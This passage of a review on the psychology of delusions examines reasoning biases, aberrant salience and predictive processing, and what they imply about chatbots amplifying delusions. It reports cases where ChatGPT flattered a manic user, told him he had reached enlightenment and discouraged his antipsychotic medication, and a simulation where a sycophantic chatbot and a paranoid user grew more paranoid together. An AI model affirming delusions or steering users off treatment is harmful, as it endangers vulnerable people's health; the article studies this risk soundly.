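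Some researchers doubt that the task measures a reasoning bias. Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, tested 75 people who had recently been in hospital with an acute psychotic episode. In a factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, the number of draws before a decision grouped with memory and verbal fluency, so patients who decide early may find it hard to keep track of the task. General cognitive ability did not predict how severe the patients' delusions were, which makes it harder to treat early decisions as a sign of whatever sustains a delusion.

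Patients may also misunderstand the instructions, but evidence from Dudley and colleagues suggests that this isn't the main reason they differ from healthy people. Practice should shrink a difference caused by misunderstanding, yet the difference was larger in studies that included practice or repeated trials. In those studies, the odds of deciding after one or two beads were 6.7 times as high for people with psychosis as for healthy people, compared with 3 times as high in studies without them. This evidence is only suggestive because the two sets of studies tested different patients.

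Test conditions are a more awkward problem. According to *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies found that only three clearly reported the conditions and 13 gave no information about them. If researchers test patients on a busy ward and controls in a quiet university room, the patients might stop early just to get away. A large trial described in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* used a similar task with fish instead of beads. It found haste in 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people, which is not a statistically significant difference. With so few controls, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size. But it also found no relationship between haste and conviction among the patients, where the sample was large.

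### The bias against disconfirmatory evidence

Another group of experiments tests whether people give up an interpretation when new evidence counts against it. In an example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate how plausible several explanations are. She might be nervous about an exam, worried about her ill mother or excited about Christmas morning. Every set of explanations also includes an absurd one. Participants then read two more statements, one at a time, and rate the explanations again after each. One of these says that Jenny can't wait for morning, which fits Christmas better than an exam or an illness. Most people then lower their ratings for the exam and the ill mother, but people with a bias against disconfirmatory evidence lower them less.

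*Belief Revision and Delusions* (Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier version with pictures, by the psychologists Moritz and Woodward. A drawing of a mermaid appeared piece by piece, and at first it could have been a fish or a seal. As the fish became implausible, deluded patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of it less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did, but their ratings of the mermaid rose as much as everyone else's. Participants had to rate up to nine interpretations, and Kaliuzhna and colleagues suggest that patients who struggle to concentrate may have attended to the right answer and neglected to lower their ratings of the others.

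Later work suggests that the problem is broader than its name implies. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019) discusses a study that included 43 patients with delusions and analysed all the ratings together. The severely deluded patients rated the disproved explanations too high and the correct one too low. McLean and colleagues found that patients with current delusions made less use of both confirming and disconfirming evidence. These results are more consistent with a general weakness in using evidence than with a selective resistance to being contradicted.

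Some evidence suggests that these biases are specific to delusions. McLean and colleagues found both to be stronger in people with schizophrenia who currently had delusions than in those without. People with other psychiatric illnesses and no delusions did not differ from healthy people. But only eight studies measured the disconfirmatory bias, and Ward and Garety note that several were not designed to compare patients with and without delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (Samson, Livet and colleagues, 2024) graded the evidence for each comparison as poor or poor to moderate, mainly because the samples were small and the estimates imprecise.

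The bias seems more relevant than haste to how firmly people hold a delusion. In Halverson and colleagues' analysis, the measures from this task formed a belief-updating factor, the only factor related to delusional conviction, though the relationship was weak and narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06). The same factor included how often people changed their minds during a version of the beads task. Patients who integrated evidence poorly on this task therefore tended to change their minds too readily on the beads task, which is hard to describe as rigidity.

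People without a psychotic illness can also revise beliefs poorly. In *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) studied positive schizotypy, a trait that includes odd beliefs and unusual perceptions. Participants interpreted social situations and could skip pictures that would have clarified them. People high in the trait revised their interpretations less well but were as willing as others to look at more information. A chatbot user high in this trait might ask many questions about a worrying idea and still fail to use the answers.

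### Taking advice from strangers

In the bead and picture tasks, nobody offers participants an opinion, as a chatbot would. Kaliuzhna and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a chatbot conversation, testing 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients were clinically stable, took antipsychotic medication and had been ill for an average of eight years. All but two had at least mild delusions.

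Everyone answered 35 questions about dates, such as when Marilyn Monroe died, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They then saw the questions again, each with an answer from another person of similar age and education, and gave a final answer. Each piece of advice came from a different person. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

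Suppose someone first guesses 1950 for the year of Monroe's death, sees that another person said 1966, and settles on 1958. She has moved 8 of the 16 years toward the other person's answer, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

The patients with schizophrenia gave the advice an average weight of 0.54, compared with 0.39 for the healthy people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people with schizophrenia generally failed to revise their beliefs. Few people in either group chose an answer between their own and the other person's. Patients kept their own answer 36% of the time and switched completely to the other person's 45% of the time, compared with 53% and 28% for healthy people. The two groups were about equally accurate and confident before they saw the advice, so a difference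 in knowledge does not explain why the patients took more of it.

This does not make the patients gullible. The advice was wrong by about 12 years on average, while the participants' own first answers were wrong by about 28 years in the healthy group and 30 in the patient group. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight for the patients to give the advice was roughly

30² / (30² + 12²) ≈ 0.86

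and the figure for the healthy people is almost the same. Nobody had been told how accurate the advice was, but both groups would have done better to follow it more. The patients' extra willingness did not make them more accurate overall, as both groups ended up about 16 years out.

Kaliuzhna and colleagues offer several explanations for the patients' openness to advice. People with schizophrenia may give extra weight to whatever information is in front of them, and the advice was the last thing they read. They may also have trouble telling their own thoughts from other people's, and so treat the advice as something they already knew. Years of following medical instructions are a less likely cause, since patients who had been ill for longer did not take more advice.

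Patients with more severe delusions tended to give the advice more weight, the opposite of what a general deficit predicts. Delusion scores and advice-taking shared about 19% of their variation. But the study included only 30 patients, and the researchers tried several shapes of curve for each symptom and reported those that fitted best, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The experiment is good evidence against a general failure to revise beliefs, like that of the man in the earlier example who gives all later evidence a tenth of its proper weight. It is weaker evidence about a selective failure, because the date of Monroe's death mattered little to anyone taking part, and average confidence in the first answers was only about 2 out of 5. Kaliuzhna and colleagues cite a study in which patients resisted contrary evidence only when they held a belief strongly, so they looked separately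 at answers that people had rated 4 or 5 for confidence. Patients gave advice on these answers a weight of 0.24, and healthy people gave it 0.09. The difference was not significant, and only 15 patients and 17 healthy people had enough confident answers to include, but there was no sign that the patients were more stubborn.

The experiment's main limitation for understanding chatbots is that it measured only responses to disagreement. When the advice matched the participant's first answer, the formula required dividing by zero, so the researchers had to drop those cases, about 2% of the answers. A chatbot that agrees with its user produces the kind of case they dropped. The advisers also answered without knowing what the participant had said, whereas a chatbot has read the user's opinion before it replies.

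### Advice about the delusion itself

Patients with delusions may readily accept a stranger's advice on a neutral fact, such as the date of a coronation, but reject everything their family says about the delusion. In one study of 100 patients with delusions, 76 could not think of any other explanation for their experiences, 21 thought of one and three thought of two. Ward and Garety report that about half of people with delusions will not accept that they might be mistaken. Samson and colleagues found fairly good evidence that this inflexibility goes with stronger conviction, but they warn that the interviews used to measure inflexibility overlap with the symptom itself. For example, a patient who says he cannot possibly be wrong is also expressing conviction.

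Distrust could explain the contrast between the coronation and the delusion. Healthy people give advice more weight when they trust the adviser, think the adviser is an expert or have had good advice from that person before. Some patients believe that the people who contradict them are part of the conspiracy. A man who distrusts his wife and his doctor but trusts a chatbot would give little weight to their doubts and a lot to its agreement, even if he could weigh evidence well. To others, he would seem to reject contrary evidence selectively.

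Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett mention a similar possibility, that people with delusions keep the capacity to respond to evidence but their motives and recurring strange experiences mask it. This would explain why the patients used advice about dates reasonably. It would also mean that laboratory tests with neutral material could miss the problem, because they remove the distrust, motives and experiences that mask the capacity.

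### Delusion-proneness and agreeable chatbots

The obvious next experiment is to measure people's proneness to delusions and test whether agreeable chatbots affect the more prone people differently. A search of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, found no such experiment for delusion-proneness, schizotypy or paranoia. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may more easily help build a delusion in people who jump to conclusions or who see intentions everywhere, a tendency common in paranoia. They present this as a hypothesis, mainly about people who already have a psychotic illness.

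*Technological folie à deux* reports a simulation of paranoid conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a simulated user with confirmation bias. Each conversation began with the user, who had not been invited to a team lunch, wondering whether colleagues were excluding them. Over 10 conversations, both the user and the chatbot became more paranoid. Because the researchers chose the user's biases, the result shows that such a spiral is possible, but not whether delusion-prone people respond this way.

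A proper experiment would need a chatbot that disagrees as well as one that agrees. If delusion-prone people discount only contrary evidence, they would respond to an agreeable chatbot just like everyone else in a short session, and testing that chatbot alone would wrongly suggest that they were at no extra risk. A disagreeing chatbot, however, would change their minds less than other people's. Both chatbots would affect them less than other people if they discounted all new evidence, and more if they gave extra weight to the latest opinion, as the patients in the dates experiment may have done.

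### Which deficits would make agreement more powerful

The possible deficits have different consequences for a user who receives a chatbot's agreement, or its disagreement:

| Deficit | Effect of agreement | Effect of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on little evidence | A few replies are enough | Strong if it comes early, weak once the user has decided |
| Discounting only contrary evidence | Normal at first, but builds up over time | Weak |
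| Discounting all new evidence | Weak | Weak |
| Overrating far-fetched explanations | Strong when the chatbot supplies one | Depends on whether it offers a better explanation |
| Giving extra weight to the latest opinion | Strong | Equally strong |

Users who decide on little evidence need fewer chatbot replies to become convinced of a delusion. Suppose two users start with even odds that a belief is true and treat each agreeing reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A user who makes up her mind at 2 to 1 needs two replies, while one who waits for 10 to 1 needs six and has more time to hear from somebody else. Haste alone does not favour the delusion, though, because a hasty user would accept a sensible explanation just as quickly if the chatbot offered it first.

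Some evidence from the disconfirmatory-evidence task suggests that people with delusions overrate far-fetched explanations. McLean and colleagues pooled six studies and found that patients with current delusions rated absurd interpretations higher than patients without current delusions did. This resembles McKay's bias towards explanatory adequacy, except that the absurd interpretations did not explain anything well. Samson and colleagues graded this evidence, too, as poor.

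Users who give extra weight to the latest opinion would be easy to mislead but also easy to correct. Similarly, an older beads study by Garety and colleagues found that patients with delusions were readier than healthy people to change their minds about which jar the beads came from after seeing a single bead of the wrong colour. Such users would be at high risk with a chatbot that always agreed, because its agreement would usually be the last opinion they had heard. They might do well with a chatbot that disagreed when it should.

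Of the deficits in the table, a broad insensitivity to new evidence is the least supported explanation of delusions. Some patients make less use of both confirming and disconfirming evidence about Jenny's sleepless night, but patients with schizophrenia who were asked about dates moved their answers more than halfway towards strangers' answers. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a chatbot's replies have no effect on someone who already has delusions. People with delusions may still be insensitive to evidence about particular beliefs, especially those they hold strongly and care about, but nobody has yet tested this with advice about such beliefs.

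## Aberrant salience: when ordinary events seem to matter too much

Experiments with beads, pictures and dates measure how people judge an idea once they have it, but they don't explain why a man would search a restaurant receipt for messages. *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* quotes the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, who argued in 1995 that researchers should worry less about how people arrive at false statements and more about how they come to find the wrong things significant. *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (Kapur, 2003) gave the best-known explanation of how this happens.

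### From dopamine to delusion

Salience is the quality that makes something stand out and seem to matter. Kapur's account begins with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that normally helps turn neutral information into something a person wants or wants to avoid. When a woman is hungry, a café sign stands out from the rest of the street, though it would mean little to her just after a meal. Wanting food is different from enjoying it, because drugs that block dopamine reduce the drive to get food without any obvious effect on the pleasure of eating it.

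Kapur proposes that before a psychosis the brain starts releasing dopamine whether or not anything relevant is happening. Things the person sees or thinks about then seem important for no reason. One patient recalled becoming "fascinated by the little insignificant things around me". Most people have had a moment when a song or a stranger's remark seemed oddly meaningful, but the feeling soon passed. In a developing psychosis it keeps coming back, for days or even years, and the person grows perplexed and anxious and looks for an explanation. The state can also be exciting. *Targeting the Roots of Psychosis* (Marano, Lisci and colleagues, 2025) describes a sense of being on the verge of an important discovery.

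In this account, the delusion is the explanation the person reaches. People build it from their own concerns and culture, so the same chemical disturbance might lead a patient in Africa to blame a shaman and a patient in Toronto to blame the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The explanation brings relief and then affects what the person notices, so that he finds confirmation in strangers' glances, newspaper headlines and newsreaders' lapel pins.

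The stronger the feeling that an event matters, the more firmly the person may believe it has a special meaning. In an example from *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*, someone has left a newspaper open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild psychotic-like traits might wonder whether this is a sign, while a person with active psychosis may be convinced that it is a warning about their own emails.

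The antipsychotic drugs in use when Kapur wrote all blocked dopamine, and he argues that they work by dampening salience. In a 1956 experiment, rats that had learned that a bell came before an electric shock tried to get away when they heard the bell. After an antipsychotic, they ignored the bell but still reacted to the shock. Patients tend to report early in treatment that an idea bothers them less, though they may go on believing it for years. The drug blocks dopamine within days, but the patient still has to work through the belief over weeks and months, much as other people give up cherished beliefs. If the patient stops the drug, the old idea usually regains its force, so a man whose delusion was about police from the 52nd division will probably fear the same police again.

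### Stress and adversity

Kapur did not try to explain why the dopamine system goes wrong. Howes and Murray (2014) argue that genes, early harm to the brain and childhood adversity make the system oversensitive, so that it produces and releases too much dopamine. *Epigenetics, Stress, and Their Potential Impact on Brain Network Function* describes the rest of their model as a loop. The oversensitive system responds abnormally to stress. Misplaced salience and paranoia amplify this response, and the psychosis eventually becomes entrenched. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* lists social conditions such as migration and city life among the stressors that may affect dopamine.

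A woman who suspects that her neighbours are watching her has good reason to feel stressed, and the stress makes more of their behaviour seem significant. A chatbot could therefore make her worse by frightening her, even if it gave her no new reason to believe she was being watched.

### Dopamine scans

Researchers can estimate how much dopamine a living brain makes by injecting a radioactive form of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. They then measure its uptake in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for reward and movement. According to *Cognitive Function and Monoamine Neurotransmission in Schizophrenia*, most such studies found raised dopamine production in schizophrenia, and meta-analyses found that the difference was large.

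The evidence from before the illness is weaker. *The Salience Theory of Delusions* (McKenna, 2017) reviews studies by Oliver Howes and colleagues of people with mild or brief psychotic symptoms. In the first, 24 people at risk took up 6.3% more L-DOPA than 12 healthy people, and a second group of 26 gave a similar result. In a follow-up, those who later became psychotic had started with higher uptake than those who did not, but only after the researchers excluded six people who also had schizotypal personality disorder. A later study, *Glutamatergic and dopaminergic function and the relationship to outcome*, found that dopamine production at the start accounted for about 12% of the variation in how much people's psychotic symptoms worsened. A scan would therefore poorly predict which individuals will become ill.

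Raised dopamine production does not show that people find the wrong things important. A more direct test is to scan people's brains when they see a cue that they might win money. A meta-analysis of 23 such studies found that the lower part of the striatum responded less in people with psychosis, or at risk of it, than in healthy people. McKenna points out that the theory seems to require the opposite. But these studies measure the difference between responses to a money cue and a neutral one, so an excessive response to the neutral cue would also shrink that difference. One small study found a hint of this excessive response in the midbrain, so the theory remains possible but not well supported.

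### The Salience Attribution Test

*Do patients with schizophrenia exhibit aberrant salience?* (Roiser, Stephan and colleagues, 2008) introduced a behavioural test. Participants press a button as quickly as they can when a black square appears, and on half the trials they can win money. Before each square they see a red or blue picture of an animal or a household object. For one participant, blue pictures might come with a chance to win money 87.5% of the time and red pictures 12.5% of the time, while animals and objects each do so half the time. Nobody tells the participant that only the colour predicts the chance to win.

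Participants later estimate how often each type of picture came with money. The true rates are equal, so someone who estimates 60% for animals and 40% for objects has an explicit aberrant salience score of 20 points. The researchers also calculate an implicit score from the difference in the person's response times after animals and after objects.

The 20 patients, nearly all with schizophrenia, scored about the same as 17 healthy people on both measures, possibly because most of the patients were taking antipsychotics. But the 13 patients with delusions had explicit scores about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the seven without. Explicit scores rose just as strongly with negative symptoms such as apathy and social withdrawal, so high scores are not specific to delusions. Scores were unrelated to performance on the beads task, so finding the wrong things important may be a separate problem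 from deciding too quickly.

Some of the same researchers later found higher explicit scores in people at risk of psychosis, especially those with stronger delusion-like ideas. They then expected high scores in patients with severe, lasting delusions. In *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?*, Abboud, Roiser and colleagues (2016) tested 18 people whose delusions had persisted despite treatment with at least two antipsychotics. The patients' explicit scores averaged about 10 points, compared with 12.5 for healthy people. Their implicit scores were higher than normal in the first half of the test but not in the second. The study was too small to detect anything but a big difference, but it suggests that aberrant salience may help start a delusion without being needed to keep it going.

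In *Aberrant salience and reward processing* (2020), people with schizophrenia scored well above people with anxiety, and further above people with no mental disorder, on the Aberrant Salience Inventory, a self-report questionnaire. But their answers did not correlate with their scores on the Salience Attribution Test. Neumann and Linscott (2018), in *Aberrant Salience*, report that an earlier study of the general population had also found no relationship between the two. At least one of them must therefore measure something other than aberrant salience, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the questionnaire to screen chatbot users.

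The relationship between the test and dopamine is also unclear. *Longitudinal alterations in motivational salience processing in ultra-high-risk subjects for psychosis* cites a study in which healthy people with more dopamine in the lower striatum had higher aberrant salience scores. In *Salience attribution and its relationship to cannabis-induced psychotic symptoms*, implicit scores were lower in people who produced more dopamine, although only six people had both measurements. *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience* notes that the idea of aberrant salience describes patients' experience well, but that researchers have struggled to measure it in behaviour.

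### What a chatbot adds to the search for meaning

On this theory, a person could reason almost normally and still become deluded, because too many events seem to need explaining. Suppose a woman who has barely slept for a week keeps noticing the number 47. She starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that someone is sending her a message. A rested person would treat each sighting as chance and give it a likelihood ratio of 1. To her, each one feels too meaningful to be an accident, so she gives it a ratio of 2. After ten sightings the odds are

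1/10,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

or about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 9%. She is uneasy but not convinced. She then tells a chatbot, which points out that 47 also appears in her phone number, her brother's old address and three other places. If these feel as significant as the first ten, the odds rise to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%.

She has applied Bayes' rule correctly and given the chatbot's opinion no weight. Her mistake was the ratio of 2, which she based on how the sightings felt. The chatbot harmed the man with the crackling wall in the earlier example because he counted its agreement as evidence, but it harms her by finding more coincidences. ChatGPT did much the same for Stein-Erik Soelberg when it found references to his mother and the intelligence agencies in his receipt.

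The effect of the reply also depends on when it arrives. If the woman already believes that the government is sending her the number, a chatbot that agrees is one more source of confirmation. If she is still puzzled, the reply may determine which delusion she develops, or whether she develops one. Before chatbots, she would have had to put an explanation together herself, perhaps over months. A chatbot can offer one that fits her life within seconds, in the middle of the night, when no one else is awake to suggest another.

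A harmless explanation might also bring relief if it came early enough. One reply to the woman might say that the number is a message she is starting to understand. Another might acknowledge that it is unsettling when the number keeps catching her attention, mention that a week of bad sleep can make things feel significant, and leave open whether the number means anything. Both take her experience seriously, but only the first gives her a delusional explanation. The theory predicts that the choice of reply would make a large difference while she is searching for a meaning and a smaller difference after she has settled on one.

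Leaving the meaning open takes more than withholding an explanation. If a chatbot asks the woman what she thinks the number is trying to tell her, it assumes that there is a message and prompts her to look for it again. An excited tone could also make the number seem more important, whatever the chatbot says.

### A case of drug-induced mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) uses the theory to interpret the case of a man in his thirties, drawing on a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became euphoric, talked rapidly,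 and believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

The conversation began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. He was using GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", or making sense of a drug experience afterwards. In the transcript, he phrased many of his grandiose ideas as questions. He asked whether he had "completed life", and ChatGPT told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". He also asked what mania was, whether his experiences were real and whether the chatbot's answers were correct. These questions fit Kapur's description of someone looking for an explanation, although his grandiose beliefs were fixed by the time he reached hospital.

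ChatGPT sometimes urged caution, advising him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that "You've shifted your perception so dramatically that reality feels upgraded". That reply corrects the literal claim but makes the experience seem just as important. If the theory is right, such a correction does little good, because the feeling of importance drives the search for an explanation.

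Shah and Morrin suggest that the chatbot's grandiose replies and its mirroring of his mood made his thoughts and experiences more salient, and that delusions may have arisen to make sense of them. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he cited this advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. On this theory, the advice could have done as much harm as the grandiose replies, because it delayed a drug that dampens salience.

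His doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, took medication for sleep, had psychological therapy and followed a care plan that included "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He was still mildly manic when he later entered a private hospital. There he refused olanzapine again, but recovered without it over the following weeks.

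It is impossible to tell from this case how much the chatbot contributed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, and the patient had also lost sleep, run up gambling debts and been under stress at work. His recovery doesn't clarify this either, because the drugs had worn off and he had started sleeping, taken olanzapine and stopped using ChatGPT. He thought that technology had amplified his vulnerability. He had used AI for years and trusted it, and he said that the conversation never had to end because the computer could always reply.

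### Conditions that raise risk for a time

The drugs and lost sleep in this case are among the temporary conditions in which the theory expects ordinary things to seem too important. The best evidence concerns stimulants. Amphetamine releases dopamine. Kapur notes that a single dose does not make most healthy people psychotic, but that long use can produce a state resembling schizophrenia. One dose can briefly bring back old symptoms in people who have been psychotic before. Methylphenidate, the stimulant Ms. A took, also raises dopamine, although an ordinary prescription is very different from heavy amphetamine use.

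The evidence on cannabis is weaker. Of the 12 people in the cannabis study who had psychotic symptoms after taking the drug, those with stronger symptoms had higher explicit scores on the Salience Attribution Test. This could easily be a chance finding, because the group was so small and the other salience scores showed no such relationship.

Psychedelics are harder to fit into the theory. Psilocybin acts mainly on serotonin receptors and ketamine mainly on glutamate receptors, so neither is a simple example of excess dopamine. Kapur allowed that other chemical messengers might contribute to psychosis. Psychedelics may also put people at risk because users often expect the experience to mean something and, like this patient, look for the meaning afterwards.

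Sleep loss preceded Ms. A's chatbot conversations and accompanied this man's. It can contribute to mania and psychosis, but it is also one of the first symptoms of mania, so in a single case it is hard to tell which came first. Chatbot use can make sleep loss worse, because a person who feels close to a discovery has a reason to stay up talking. The longer they stay awake, the more significant everything may seem.

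Kapur thought his account might apply to manic psychosis as well as schizophrenia. People in a manic state have many ideas, feel sure the ideas are brilliant and often do not realise they are ill. A chatbot that matches their excitement could make these ideas seem even more important. Østergaard similarly suggests that emotions can spread from chatbots to users during mania.

### Who is at risk, and when

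Two-factor theory mainly marks people with impaired belief evaluation as high risk, whereas in aberrant salience theory risk depends more on timing. Someone could use a chatbot safely for years, then be at high risk for a week after taking drugs and losing sleep. People in the early stages of a first psychosis are also at risk because they are still searching for an explanation, so first-episode patients should be overrepresented among hospital cases. People who have recovered from psychosis may become vulnerable again if they stop their medication or come under severe stress. Their old chats could then add to the risk, because they can reread the idea that once troubled them.

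Conversations are riskiest when a user asks what a series of coincidences means, or feels close to a revelation, and the chatbot supplies a hidden meaning or finds more coincidences. Long conversations at night are a particular concern. People who have had a stable delusion for many years may be at less risk from this process, if Abboud and colleagues are right that they show little aberrant salience. A chatbot could still strengthen their delusion by agreeing with it.

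### Why people keep the explanation

McKenna finds the theory convincing on the feeling that neutral events are significant, but much less convincing on the fixed beliefs that follow. It does not explain why these beliefs are often bizarre when a more ordinary explanation would do. It also implies that a period in which events seem strangely significant always comes before a delusion, but some patients develop delusions without such a period.

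The theory has most trouble explaining why a person keeps one explanation after better ones become available. The woman who sees 47 everywhere could decide that she needs some sleep. If she decides instead that someone is sending her messages, she should be able to change her mind once she has slept and the number no longer stands out. Kapur argues that by then the belief has become part of how she understands the world, so it can remain after the feeling goes. But people revise ordinary beliefs that they have held for years, so something else must be preserving this one. Abboud and colleagues suggest that some patients cannot unlearn associations they formed earlier, which would be a second impairment much like the one in two-factor theory. A chatbot could also help preserve the belief by giving her new reasons for it after the feeling that prompted it has gone.

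## Predictive processing: how much weight a reply receives

Aberrant salience better explains why someone starts looking for a hidden meaning than why they keep the one they find. Predictive processing is an attempt to explain both with one idea. People revise a belief according to how reliable they judge each piece of information to be, and a delusion can form when those judgements go wrong. If so, two users could read the same agreeable reply and change their minds by very different amounts.

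### Prediction, error and precision

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference, in which the brain uses what it has learned to work out what is causing the signals it receives. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the modern version. The brain has a hierarchy of levels, with sights and sounds at the bottom and abstract beliefs, such as "my manager dislikes me", near the top. Each level sends predictions to the one below. The difference between a prediction and the incoming signal is called a prediction error. For example, someone who expects one more stair in the dark and hits the floor experiences a large prediction error. These errors push the higher level to revise its belief.

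Some errors deserve more attention than others. A face glimpsed in fog is poor evidence of who is standing there, while the same face in daylight is good evidence. Precision is the reliability that the brain assigns to a belief or a signal, and mathematically it is 1 divided by the variance. The new estimate is an average of the prior and the evidence, in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

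new estimate = (prior precision × prior + evidence precision × evidence) / (prior precision + evidence precision)

Suppose a woman rates how hostile her manager is towards her, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (plotting to ruin her). Her estimate is 3, with a precision of 4, which means she is fairly sure that the true figure lies between 2 and 4. She describes a tense meeting to a chatbot, and its reply implies a figure of 8. If she gives the reply a precision of 1, her estimate rises to

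(4 × 3 + 1 × 8) / (4 + 1) = 4

If she gives it a precision of 4, as much as her own belief, her estimate rises to

(4 × 3 + 4 × 8) / (4 + 4) = 5.5

Precisions add up, so in the second case her new estimate has a total precision of 8. Her sister, who knows the manager, then tells her that the right figure is about 2. If she gives her sister's view a precision of 1, her estimate falls only to

(8 × 5.5 + 1 × 2) / (8 + 1) ≈ 5.1

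If she had given the chatbot's reply a precision of 1, her sister would have brought her estimate back to about 3.7. Overrating the chatbot therefore both raises her estimate and weakens the correction that follows.

### How a delusion could form

In the standard account, the brain of someone developing psychosis gives too little precision to prior beliefs, too much to incoming signals, or both. Small mismatches that most people would ignore then seem to require a new belief. Suppose the woman's prior of 3 has a precision of only 1. She catches an ambiguous look from her manager, reads it as an 8, and gives it a precision of 4. That single look moves her belief from 3 to 7.

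Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith proposed an early version of this account in 2009, and Rick Adams and colleagues developed it in 2013. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* explains that Adams's version places the fault in the brain's estimates of precision. The woman combines her information correctly but misjudges how reliable each part of it is. Adams and colleagues would say that her inference is the best available from her own point of view.

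Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016) suggest in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* that prediction errors that keep arriving for no good reason may give the person a strong sense that the world has changed and that their old understanding of it no longer works. This description is close to Kapur's account of dopamine but also involves other chemical messengers, especially glutamate. It may also explain why delusions are so often about other people. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, so beliefs about them are uncertain even in healthy people, and an inflated prediction error can easily change those beliefs.

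### Why a delusion might last

An obvious problem with this account is that someone who revises beliefs too readily should give up a delusion as easily as they adopted it. This problem has had less attention than it deserves. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) found 74 published models that touched on why delusions last, but only two that focused on the question.

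One answer is that when low-level predictions are unreliable, the brain may compensate by relying more on abstract beliefs higher in the hierarchy to interpret what it receives. Once the woman believes that her manager is plotting against her, his neutral expressions begin to look hostile.

Corlett and colleagues suggest another answer, which they call speculative. If errors keep coming whatever the person believes, the brain may learn to disregard them, and the belief the person holds at that point then stays in place.

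A third possibility is that recalling a delusion strengthens it. In an experiment by Corlett's group, volunteers learned to associate a signal with something pleasant or unpleasant. The next day, the researchers gave them either a placebo or ketamine, a drug that can briefly produce psychosis-like experiences, and then reminded them of the association. The reminder strengthened the memory more under ketamine, and the group found the same effect in rats with fear memories. If delusions behave in the same way, arguing with a patient could strengthen the belief by bringing it to mind, and so could discussing it with a chatbot every evening. But a learned response to a signal is much simpler than a belief about a manager's plans, and Corlett and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

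People with delusions can also turn contrary evidence into support. Corlett and colleagues imagine a man with Capgras delusion who sees his relatives hug the supposed impostor and concludes that they are part of the deception, so he changes his opinion of his relatives and keeps the delusion.

### Evidence for faulty prediction errors

Some of the best evidence comes from touch. In one experiment, a device presses on a person's finger, and the person then presses on the same finger to reproduce the force. Healthy people press too hard, because the brain predicts the sensation their own action will produce and cancels part of it. Corlett and colleagues report that patients with schizophrenia are more accurate, as are healthy people with more delusion-like ideas. This result is harder to dismiss than most, because poor concentration or a misunderstanding of the task would be unlikely to make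 patients more accurate.

Brain scans provide more direct evidence. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment in which participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy people, the right prefrontal cortex responded much more when an outcome contradicted their prediction than when it confirmed it. This difference was smaller in people with delusions, as if expected outcomes also surprised them. According to Corlett and colleagues, healthy volunteers on ketamine showed a similar pattern, and among patients in a first episode of psychosis, the abnormality was greater in those with more severe delusions.

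Much of this work comes from the theory's proponents, though other groups have found links between prediction-error signals and delusions. Critics have challenged the design of the experiments. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* adds that researchers have few direct measures of the brain processes involved and do not yet know whether the human brain works this way.

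### Early impressions and delusion severity

Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, tested how patients weigh what they already believe. They gave a version of the beads task to 24 patients, 11 of them unmedicated, and 21 healthy people. Participants started each trial with $30, paid 30 cents for every bead they drew and lost $15 if they named the wrong jar. They could draw up to eight beads, which stayed visible on the screen. Before each draw, they estimated the probability of one jar. The session lasted at least half an hour, so nobody could leave early by guessing quickly.

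The researchers described each person's estimates with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

new belief = a × old belief + b × evidence from the new bead

Here beliefs and evidence are logarithms of odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. If a and b are both 1, the person follows the rule exactly. A lower value of a means earlier beads fade from the estimate, and a higher value means they count for more. Patients with more severe delusions had higher values of a (r = 0.46), a correlation that accounts for about a fifth of the variation in severity. The weight patients gave to new beads was not significantly related to severity.

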